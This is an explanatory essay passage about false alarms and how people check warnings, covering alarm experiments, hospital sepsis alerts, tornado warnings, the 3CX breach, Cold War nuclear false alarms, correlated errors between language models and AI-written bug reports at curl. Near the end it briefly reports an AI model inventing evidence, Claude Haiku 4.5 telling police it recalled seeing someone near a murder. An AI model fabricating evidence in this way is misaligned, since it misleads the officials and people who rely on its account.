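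Ideally, people's compliance with alarms would depend only on how often the alarms are true, and their reliance on silence only on how often silence is correct. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 20% of the warnings were true and silence was correct 99.8% of the time. Someone who knew this would doubt every warning but still trust silence almost completely.

People don't fully separate compliance from reliance. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students do a joystick task while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in half of the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded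 falsely but caught only 8 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which type of error to expect.

False alarms harmed performance more than misses did. Students whose system was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond after a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm and 0.91 seconds for those with no alarm. They were also less accurate than the students without an alarm, even though 56% of their alarms were true, a higher precision than any of the sepsis models achieve. The delay suggests that they checked the gauge before responding, yet they still accepted about a third of the false alarms.

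Their reliance on the alarm also suffered. The alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even while it was silent, they did worse at the joystick task than the perfect-alarm group, probably because they kept glancing at the gauge. Misses damaged only reliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95% of the failures the alarm missed, and did somewhat worse at the joystick task as a result, but they responded to the alarm as fast as the perfect-alarm group did.

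Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* found the same asymmetry with an aid that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". In the two groups whose green cues were right 90% of the time, students put some trust in those cues if 95% of the red ones were right, but none if only 75% were. In the other two groups, the accuracy of the green cues made no significant difference to how students responded to red ones. With only about 15 students per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

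People may notice false alarms more easily than misses, but that doesn't seem to explain the asymmetry. It remained when Wiczorek and colleagues made the two equally visible by showing a cue every time and telling students after each image whether they had been right. They suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign of unreliability makes them check for themselves. They also cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses cut reliance sharply, but compliance fell only after a larger drop in precision. How much damage each type of error does may therefore depend on the task.

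In most workplaces, false alarms are easier to notice than missed problems. A nurse who examines a patient can often tell soon that an alert was false, but staff may not discover a problem the system missed for days, if ever. They may therefore grow too skeptical of alarms while still assuming too readily that no alarm means no problem.

People tend to respond to fewer alarms when more of them are false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% responded to nearly all or nearly none.

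Responding to the same share of alarms as are true, known as matching, is usually a poor strategy, though it seems reasonable. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true, that nobody can tell which, and that responding to a false alarm does 1 unit of harm while ignoring a true one does 10. Responding to every alarm does 75 units of harm, and ignoring them all does 250. Responding to a random quarter of them does about 206, because it misses about three-quarters of the real dangers.

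People can also respond too much. In an experiment in Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students monitoring a simulated production process only partly adjusted their responses to the accuracy of the warnings. Until the end of the experiment, they kept responding to warnings that carried no information.

### What happens in hospitals

The best-known case of excessive hospital alerts is the first version of Epic's sepsis model. At the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, it would have given alerts in 18% of 38,455 hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Some of its correct alerts were probably of little use. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a later study of 77,000 patients suggested that the model drew on treatments and tests clinicians order once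 they suspect sepsis. Alerts that only confirm a clinician's suspicion count as correct, but they can be almost as wearing as false ones.

These figures describe the original version of Epic's model. Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong and colleagues found that it did better on every measure at all four health systems they studied. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the original's precision was between 7% and 14%, about half that of the new version. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 healthcare organizations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

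Such validation studies measure how many alerts staff would face, but not how staff respond to them. Some of the best evidence on staff responses comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins researchers. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) followed the model through 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals over two years. TREWS flagged 82% of sepsis cases, and about a quarter of the patients it flagged had sepsis by the criteria the researchers applied later.

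Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the TREWS alerts, and for 73% within three hours. If they had behaved like the students in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, they would have responded to about a quarter. Earlier systems typically got responses to between 6% and 45% of alerts. One likely reason for the difference is that TREWS flagged few patients, only about nine a day per hospital if all five hospitals ran it for the full two years. Another is that checking a patient takes much less effort than treating one.

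Clinicians still showed signs of fatigue. When patients had sepsis, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. They were also more likely to dismiss a true alert in the evening or at night. But clinicians who had recently used the system were 22% more likely to evaluate the next alert in time. A burst of alerts seems to discourage people from responding, while regular use of a fairly accurate system seems to encourage them.

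Clinicians didn't always judge the alerts they evaluated correctly. They confirmed 71% of evaluated alerts for patients who had sepsis and about a quarter of those for patients who didn't. Some of the dismissals may have been right when the clinician made them, because TREWS prompted clinicians to judge whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and some patients may have developed it later. But clinicians were more likely to dismiss true alerts for patients without the typical symptoms, whom a warning could help most.

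Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed the alert or didn't evaluate it in that time. Henry and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but part of the gap could still exist because clinicians confirm the most obvious cases, which they would have treated quickly anyway.

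This problem was more serious in a trial of software that predicts cardiac arrest. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covered 35,627 hospital admissions, of which 2,906 triggered an alert. Staff could decide whether to review each patient, and they reassessed or treated 48% within 24 hours. Of these patients, 1.06% (roughly 15) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% (roughly 31) of the other patients with alerts. Because staff chose whom to reassess or treat, the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. The more solid finding is that about half of the patients with alerts were not reassessed or treated within a day.

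Randomized trials avoid this problem, and their results are positive but modest. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis in which alerting clinicians and automatically messaging a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In a Thai hospital, an AI alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, though the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

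*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which patients in emergency departments with sepsis alerts had a 19% lower risk of death. Most research does not measure what happens to patients. Only three of the 11 studies of AI sepsis alerts in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* did.

Alerts can therefore help even when most of them are false, if there are few enough for staff to check. Continuous monitoring with wearable sensors has often produced too many. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that looked at alerts, and 30 of those studies reported mainly negative effects. Some nurses ignored alarms, and some hospitals switched them off.

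### Whether tornado warnings lose their effect

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that so many false alarms will lead people to stop taking shelter.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. They found that similar tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. This is evidence that frequent false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. The study's main strength is that it measured actual casualties, but it didn't observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms might also differ from others in ways the analysis didn't capture.

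LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested how false alarms affect people's decisions in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low false-alarm levels both led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing false alarms had no significant effect on whether people followed the advice.

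*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found even less reason to worry. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, the actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms didn't predict whether residents took protective action. Residents had little idea what that share was and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. This is a problem for the simplest reading of Simmons and Sutter's result, because people can't consciously discount warnings for a false-alarm record they don't know about. However, people may describe themselves in surveys as more careful than they are.

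The reassuring studies probably don't apply to hospital wards or security teams, even if they are right about tornadoes. A household might get a few tornado warnings a year, each about its own survival. The typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study got more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug warnings a year, all about other people.

### A week of dismissed warnings at 3CX

Distrust can lead people to dismiss a true alarm even when they aren't overloaded. 3CX, which makes software for phone calls over the internet, had more than 600,000 customers and 12 million daily users in March 2023, according to *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious* (Goodin, 2023). Attackers had tampered with the company's desktop program, so customers who installed a genuine, digitally signed copy also installed malware.

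Splunk's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* recounts that on March 22 the security firm SentinelOne saw a surge in detections of the 3CX program. SentinelOne's software reacted to how the program behaved and automatically quarantined the installers. The same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone was seeing the problem with other security products. Several other products had also begun to flag the program.

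3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register that the company responded to the SentinelOne alert by running the program through VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus tools. The scan gave an all-clear, so 3CX concluded that the alert was a false positive. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reproduces his remarks, including that this was "not unusual for VoIP apps," which make phone calls over the internet. The company repeated the scan a few days later and got the same result. On March 29 another security firm, CrowdStrike, observed the program contacting the attackers' servers and, in a few cases, attackers working by hand inside customers' systems. Galea said 3CX understood the extent of the breach only after CrowdStrike gave it full details.

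Galea's remark suggests he had learned to distrust such warnings. Security tools had wrongly flagged programs like his before, so one more flag seemed to need only a quick check. But antivirus scanners look largely for known malware, and SentinelOne had reacted to suspicious behavior, so repeating the scan added almost nothing. With 12 million daily users at risk, even a small chance of a real attack would have justified asking SentinelOne what its software had detected.

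According to Fortinet, a security company, many organizations took the alerts for false positives and set their security software to exempt the program. This made the problem worse than dismissing a single alert would have, because a broad exception also blocks later warnings that someone might have acted on.

Such alerts are sometimes false, so 3CX should not necessarily have treated every one as an attack. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Technology Institute, a cybersecurity college, pointed out that Microsoft's Defender software wrongly flagged many links to Zoom meetings as malicious that same week. People remember the 3CX alerts because they were true, but they rarely write about the many alerts that companies correctly dismiss.

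### Which remedies have measured effects

The most obvious remedy is to send fewer alerts, and some evidence supports it. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomized trial of public health messages in which each additional message per week cut the odds that recipients remembered a message's content by 41%. However, people who remember a message may still not act on it.

The rate at which people override alerts can fall without any change in how they respond to each kind of alert. Ancker and colleagues also cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. The pharmacists may have begun to pay more attention, but removing the alerts could account for the whole drop. If they accepted 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removed 500 that they always dismissed, they would still accept 70, now out of 500, and the override rate would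 be 86%. Removing useless alerts saves time either way. To learn whether people have become more attentive, a hospital would have to compare their responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the change.

Grouping duplicates is another way to reduce the number of alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further sepsis alerts for a patient for eight hours after each one. It greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were false. The rule is also risky because, at three of the four health systems, the typical true alert came less than eight hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. If a nurse dismissed that alert, the software would usually send no other until sepsis had set in. A safer version might resume alerts early if the patient's score rose sharply.

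Tiered alerts interrupt people only for the most serious dangers and show the rest less prominently. The best argument for them comes from a study, described by Ancker and colleagues, of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin. Expert reviewers identified the dismissed warnings that clinicians should have heeded. The only factor linked to these mistakes was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. Unlike most research on alert fatigue, this study counted errors and not just dismissals. But it didn't test tiering, and *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have shown only that tiering is feasible.

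The same review gives a similar verdict on making clinicians justify dismissing a severe alert, and on software that learns which alerts each clinician tends to dismiss and stops showing them. Such software could backfire badly, because if a doctor wrongly ignored a certain kind of warning, it would learn to hide that kind from her.

Showing people the probability has better support, at least in the laboratory. When LeClerc and Joslyn added the chance of freezing to the forecasts, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions. The underlying forecasts were no more accurate, but participants could tell strong warnings from weak ones instead of treating them all with the same suspicion.

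An urgent alert should also call for a specific action. TREWS prompted clinicians to record whether the patient had sepsis, and they responded to 89% of its alerts. With the cardiac arrest software, staff decided whether to review the patient at all, and about half of the alerts led to no reassessment or treatment within a day. This comparison is only suggestive, because the hospitals, patients and software differed, and clinicians could ignore TREWS too. The randomized trial with the pharmacist is stronger evidence that it helps to give a warning to someone with a definite job to do. But every patient in the intervention group had both the alert and the pharmacist's message, so the trial can't show how much of the 42 minutes saved came from each.

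## Checking an alarm against independent evidence

A good check uses evidence that would go wrong for different reasons than the alarm would. 3CX instead checked its alert twice with the same tool. The United States and the Soviet Union had to develop independent checks for warnings of nuclear attack, because believing a false alarm or ignoring a true one could have killed millions of people.

### Two kinds of sensor and three conferences

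After several false alarms, the US Senate asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate the missile warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes a check that uses two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Minutes later, ground radars track the missile. Other things on the ground and in the atmosphere can glow like a rocket, but few of them would also look like a missile on radar. The military calls this dual phenomenology.

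*Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article by an Air Force officer in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says that no significant action follows a satellite sighting until another kind of source confirms it. The exception is "early, substantial single-source evidence", so a strong enough alarm from one kind of sensor could bypass the rule.

Four command posts watched for an attack. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, analyzed data from all the sensors and sent its results to the other three: the Pentagon's command center, a backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. All four received data directly from the satellites and the newer coastal radars, so the other posts could compare NORAD's analysis with the raw data.

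When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference by phone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater give these counts:

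| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences about a possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

About 3% of the possible threats therefore reached the second level, and nobody had ever convened the third. The four threat assessment conferences concerned a falling rocket body that registered on radar as a missile, a simulated attack, a Soviet training launch with an unusual path, and a faulty computer chip.

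Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), counted five. Its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) adds June 6, 1980, when the chip failed again. That is probably a mistake, because a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the response below that level.

### A simulated attack, November 1979

*False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, by MIT's Forden, reports that on November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the backup command post in Maryland showed a massive Soviet attack. Their agreement was little evidence of a real attack, because a simulated one had got into NORAD's computer, which supplied what the other two posts displayed.

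In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded through the White House a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter what happened next. NORAD's staff couldn't tell at first that the attack was a simulation, and they began to alert the other posts and check whether it was real. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command had noticed that their direct sensor data didn't match the display. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, but the radars had detected none. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches.

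Brown wrote that officials had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. By then at least ten fighters had taken off, along with the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Forden adds that the crews of land-based nuclear missiles received a preliminary warning. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces.

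NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation moved into the live display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a history based on declassified documents, calls a distortion. NORAD had previously asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the military spent $16 million on a separate test facility.

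### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to their planes to start the engines, so they could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed an attack too.

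According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the display didn't follow the sequence of a plausible attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

Ending the response took much longer. Based on the times in a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, the Pentagon convened a missile display conference about 12 minutes after the alarm sounded for the bomber crews. About 12 minutes later, it convened a threat assessment conference, which lasted six minutes. The duty officer called this second conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically triggered other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The National Security Archive reports that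 it stayed in the air for several hours.

The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending the other posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its officers couldn't see the error.

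The fixes made it easier to compare sources. NORAD replaced the test message with one that contained no missile counts, and installed a display of what it was sending. According to a fact sheet circulated by Carter's national security adviser (Brzezinski, 1980), a secure phone line stayed open between the posts so that a person could override a false computer message. Under most conditions, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer was also told to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bomber crews. The previous rule was to alert them at any indication of attack.

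### Reflected sunlight, September 1983

Soviet early-warning satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against the dark of space. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) explains that the satellites could detect missiles launched from US territory but not from submarines at sea.

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported one missile from the United States and then four more. It was a false alarm. The sun, a satellite and the US missile fields had lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds toward the sensor. Podvig attributes the error to software that couldn't handle such reflections. The system had begun full operation only the year before.

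Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites, had little evidence to check the warning against. Ground radars could detect a missile only once it rose above the horizon, and after several minutes they still showed nothing. Petrov judged the warning false before any second source could have confirmed it or ruled it out. He distrusted the new system, and he had often heard that a US attack would be massive. He later said that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors about the warning before dismissing it, afterward, or not at all.

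Adding satellites reduced the risk of a repeat. Podvig writes that the full system had several watching the same area at once, which made it less likely that sunlight would blind them all. From 1984, a satellite that stayed above one point on the Earth provided another angle.

### A research rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from a US Trident submarine. Such a missile could have exploded high in the atmosphere to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the device he would use to consult his military advisers about a nuclear response.

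Forden argues that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack, because Russia's satellites still watched the US missile fields around the clock. Podvig's reconstruction of the satellites' orbits that day supports this. But the satellites couldn't check the radar report, since they weren't built to see a missile launched from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea. They could only show that no land-based missiles had followed. That was enough if a single missile made sense only as the start of a larger attack, as the Russian crews seem to have thought.

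Forden estimates that each of the four alarms probably lasted less than ten minutes, though the June 1980 conferences lasted longer. Notice of the Norwegian launch had gone out beforehand, so looking for that notice would have been the quickest check.

### How much a second source adds

A warning multiplies the odds of danger by its likelihood ratio, and a second piece of evidence multiplies them again:

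posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of the first source × ratio of the second source

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two sources works only if the sources err independently. When there is no danger, a false alarm from one must not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same must hold for misses when the danger is real. If the sources aren't independent, the second source's ratio has to be calculated from cases in which the first has already given a warning.

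Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000, and each of two independent sensors detects 90% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of other cases. Each warning then multiplies the odds of an attack by 90. The first warning raises the odds to 90 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.9%. If the second sensor also gives a warning, the odds rise to 8,100 to 10,000, a probability of about 45%.

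Now suppose the second sensor runs the same faulty software as the first. On its own it looks just as good, but it repeats 80% of the first sensor's false alarms. Its ratio is only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so its confirmation raises the probability of an attack from 0.9% to 1.0%.

| Second sensor | Probability of attack if it confirms | Probability if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45% | 0.09% |
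| Repeats 80% of the first sensor's false alarms | 1.0% | 0.45% |

The shared fault also makes silence less informative, though silence still halves the probability. In November 1979 and June 1980, silence was the decisive evidence. If satellites would miss a mass launch one time in 1,000 and radars would independently miss it one time in 100, silence from both would multiply the odds of an attack by about 1/100,000. Even an officer who had thought an attack was as likely as not could then be nearly certain that there was none. But silence from a broken sensor is not evidence, and one broken cable could silence both systems. Brown's report that the satellites and their transmission systems were working normally was therefore important.

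If a sensor that should have detected an attack first reports nothing, that is even stronger evidence that the alarm is false. In June 1978, a computer error caused one of the last radars in the warning sequence to report a threat. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that an attack was very unlikely from the start because the sensors that should have detected it earlier had not. NORAD found the error in seven minutes.

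Petrov's reasoning fits the same form. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, and most false alarms show just a few, the small number is strong evidence against an attack. But this test can fail if a fault looks like a large attack. Forden points out that if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake. The simulation at NORAD would have passed Petrov's test because its designers had made it look like a real mass attack, so only checking the sensors could reveal that it was false.

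### Alarms that outlast the deadline

Even a very good check is useless if it comes too late. *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, models the danger from false alarms that officers can't resolve in time. In the model, false alarms arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to resolve. Most are harmless, but a false alarm is dangerous if it still looks real when leaders have to decide whether to launch before enemy missiles arrive.

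A simple version shows how much the deadline matters. If there are *n* alarms a year, the average alarm takes *m* minutes to resolve, and the chance of resolving an alarm in the next minute never changes, then the expected number still unresolved after *d* minutes is:

unresolved alarms per year = n × e^(−d/m)

The National Security Archive quotes Robert Gates, a former White House aide, as saying the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. In 1979 there were 78 conferences about possible threats. If they took an average of one minute to resolve (an invented figure), about four alarms a year would still be unresolved after three minutes, and about one every 14 years after seven.

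With the three-minute deadline, halving the number of alarms would halve the number left unresolved, to about two a year. Halving the time to resolve each alarm would cut unresolved alarms to about one every five years. Under these assumptions, faster checks help far more than fewer alarms. The military's direct lines from sensors to command posts were useful because officers could check an alarm without waiting for NORAD to work out what was wrong with its computer.

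The formula probably understates the number of slow alarms. If alarms last one minute on average, one should last six minutes or more only about once in five years. But the alarm of June 1978 lasted seven minutes, and the one of November 1979, only 17 months later, lasted about six or eight. Either the average was longer than a minute or some faults were unusually hard to identify.

An unresolved alarm also doesn't have to lead to a launch. Podvig argues that Soviet forces never relied mainly on launching before enemy missiles arrived. Their commanders expected hours or days of rising tension before a war, and thought enough weapons would survive a small attack to retaliate. If he is right, Soviet commanders had more time to decide than many Western observers assumed, and the alarms of 1983 and 1995 were less dangerous than they look. Forden, by contrast, writes that Russia was briefly poised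 for a full-scale attack in 1995.

Officials had the least time to check warnings of missiles from submarines close to the coast. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as such a missile off Oregon, and the Pentagon phoned William Odom, then a military aide at the White House. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, he later said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

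### Asking a second AI model

An organization that gets a warning from one AI model can ask another whether it agrees. This is quick and inexpensive, which helps when the organization must decide soon. The more often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes, the less its answer helps the organization judge whether the warning is true.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of language models gave the same answer to questions that both got wrong. It covered 349 models on one set of tests and 71 on another. On the second set, two models from Meta gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one was built on the other. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of such questions, despite having no publicly known link.

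These two models were wrong together on about 22% of all questions, and they agreed on more than 99.87% of all questions, so each model's own error rate must also have been about 22%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 5% of questions. On this test, asking one model to check the other would have been almost the same as asking one model twice, and buying the second model from a different company would not have helped.

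The errors of more accurate models also tended to be more alike. These models make fewer errors, but when one raises a false alarm, another may be more likely to repeat it.

Some of the agreement between models comes from flawed tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 older models on more than 12,000 questions. No model answered 160 of them correctly. If the models had picked wrong answers to these 160 questions at random, the most popular wrong answer would typically have been chosen by about 23% of the models. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong answer. Where the test was flawed, the models had a good reason to agree, so measurements of shared error can be somewhat too high.

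Adding more models also has limits. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites work by Chen (2026) on a "co-failure ceiling" across 67 leading models. If every model gets a case wrong, no method of voting or choosing among their answers can get it right. The paper also cites *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a study of AI judging panels. Its title suggests that nine models gave about as much evidence as two independent ones would.

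A standard formula for averaging *n* equally correlated judgments shows how this can happen. If the correlation between any two judgments is *r*, the panel is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judgments. Nine judges are equivalent to two when *r* is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3.

An organization can measure the problem by running the second model on the first model's past warnings that people have already found to be true or false, and counting how many of each it confirms. In the earlier example of violent threats in chats, 0.9% of flagged chats were real threats. If the second model confirms 90% of the real threats and 2% of the false alarms, 29% of the confirmed warnings are real. If it confirms 60% of the false alarms instead, 1.3% are real. A second model that confirms 2% of the false alarms and one that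 confirms 60% could have the same accuracy on a public test.

Giving the checker different evidence may help more than using a different model. Two models that read the same chat both lack whatever it leaves out, much as the screens in three command posts all showed the same simulation. A second camera angle, or a call to someone who knows the student, is more like checking a satellite warning against radar data.

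### Whether luck explains the outcome

Critics of nuclear warning systems argue that the world survived these alarms through luck and a few people's good judgment rather than sound checks. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis might have led nervous officers to launch bombers or do something worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* warns that errors may one day coincide and convince the people in charge that an attack is real.

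Officials have disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater said the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the data to be false. In 1985, GAO testified that US forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the false alarms.

The argument from luck is strongest for 1983, when Petrov had no quick second source and the false attack happened to be small. It is weaker for the two American alarms, because engineers had deliberately built separate lines that gave officers direct sensor data. In 1979, those data contradicted the computer within about a minute. The timing was still partly lucky. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that morning, the satellites would have detected real launches, and the officers would have needed longer to show that these weren't the ones on the screen.

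The public record is also incomplete. Odom's memo on the June 1978 alarm mentions two earlier threat assessment conferences that year, but the government didn't release the memo until 2013. The public didn't know about a small false alarm on May 28, 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had kept no records of false data from computer faults before June 1980, though its spokesmen thought there might be two or three such cases a year.

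Even the best-known story may be linked to the wrong alarm. Gates wrote that Brzezinski was woken at 3 a.m. on November 9, 1979, and was a minute from calling the president when he learned that the warning was false. But Forden puts the November 9 alarm shortly before 9 a.m. If both times are right, Brzezinski was woken for a different alarm.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the earlier rule of thumb for samples with no finds, 50 years without such a war are consistent with a constant risk of up to 6% a year. Counting secret alarms wouldn't change that limit, but it would show how often the checks were needed.

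These four alarms also tested only whether the system would mistake a false warning for a real attack. A command post that ignored every warning would have got all four right. In June 1980, the controllers quickly recognized the false data but then seemed confused while they searched for its source. Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same controllers could have dealt with a real attack if false data had come first.

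## Checking warnings that an AI has written

A radar that mistakes a falling rocket body for a missile gives its operator only a wrong reading, but a language model that makes a comparable mistake also supplies an argument for believing it. The model may describe the evidence, name a cause and rate the danger as fluently as it would if the danger were real.

The model may have invented its evidence, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it told the Philadelphia police that it recalled seeing someone near a murder. It may have found something real and exaggerated its importance. Or it may have mistaken a safety test or a user's draft of a thriller for real events. A second model that reads the same text may well make the same mistake, so the best check is for the reviewer to reproduce the evidence herself. Programmers can often do this by running the faulty code, but an official who receives an AI's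 account of a fraud usually can't.

### From invented flaws to real ones at curl

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, thinks it has about thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. The project used to pay a bounty to outsiders who reported real security flaws. In 2025 and early 2026 people flooded it with AI-written reports, many of them about flaws that didn't exist.

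Stenberg first tried to filter out these reports by adding a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI, according to LWN, a news site about free software. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Reporters he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and the project shut the bounty down on February 1, 2026.

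A ban on AI-written reports, even if everyone had obeyed it, would soon have kept out nearly all the true ones. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports improved sharply from March, though almost every one now involved AI. The maintainers confirmed 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as large a share as in 2024, before AI reports became a problem. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty and how much from better models, because the two changes came so close together.

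Better reports made the maintainers' job harder. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). A similar share of them were true, so the number of real vulnerabilities must have grown about as fast. For each vulnerability, somebody had to verify the claim, assess its severity, write a patch, find when the flaw had entered the code, and write a public explanation. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

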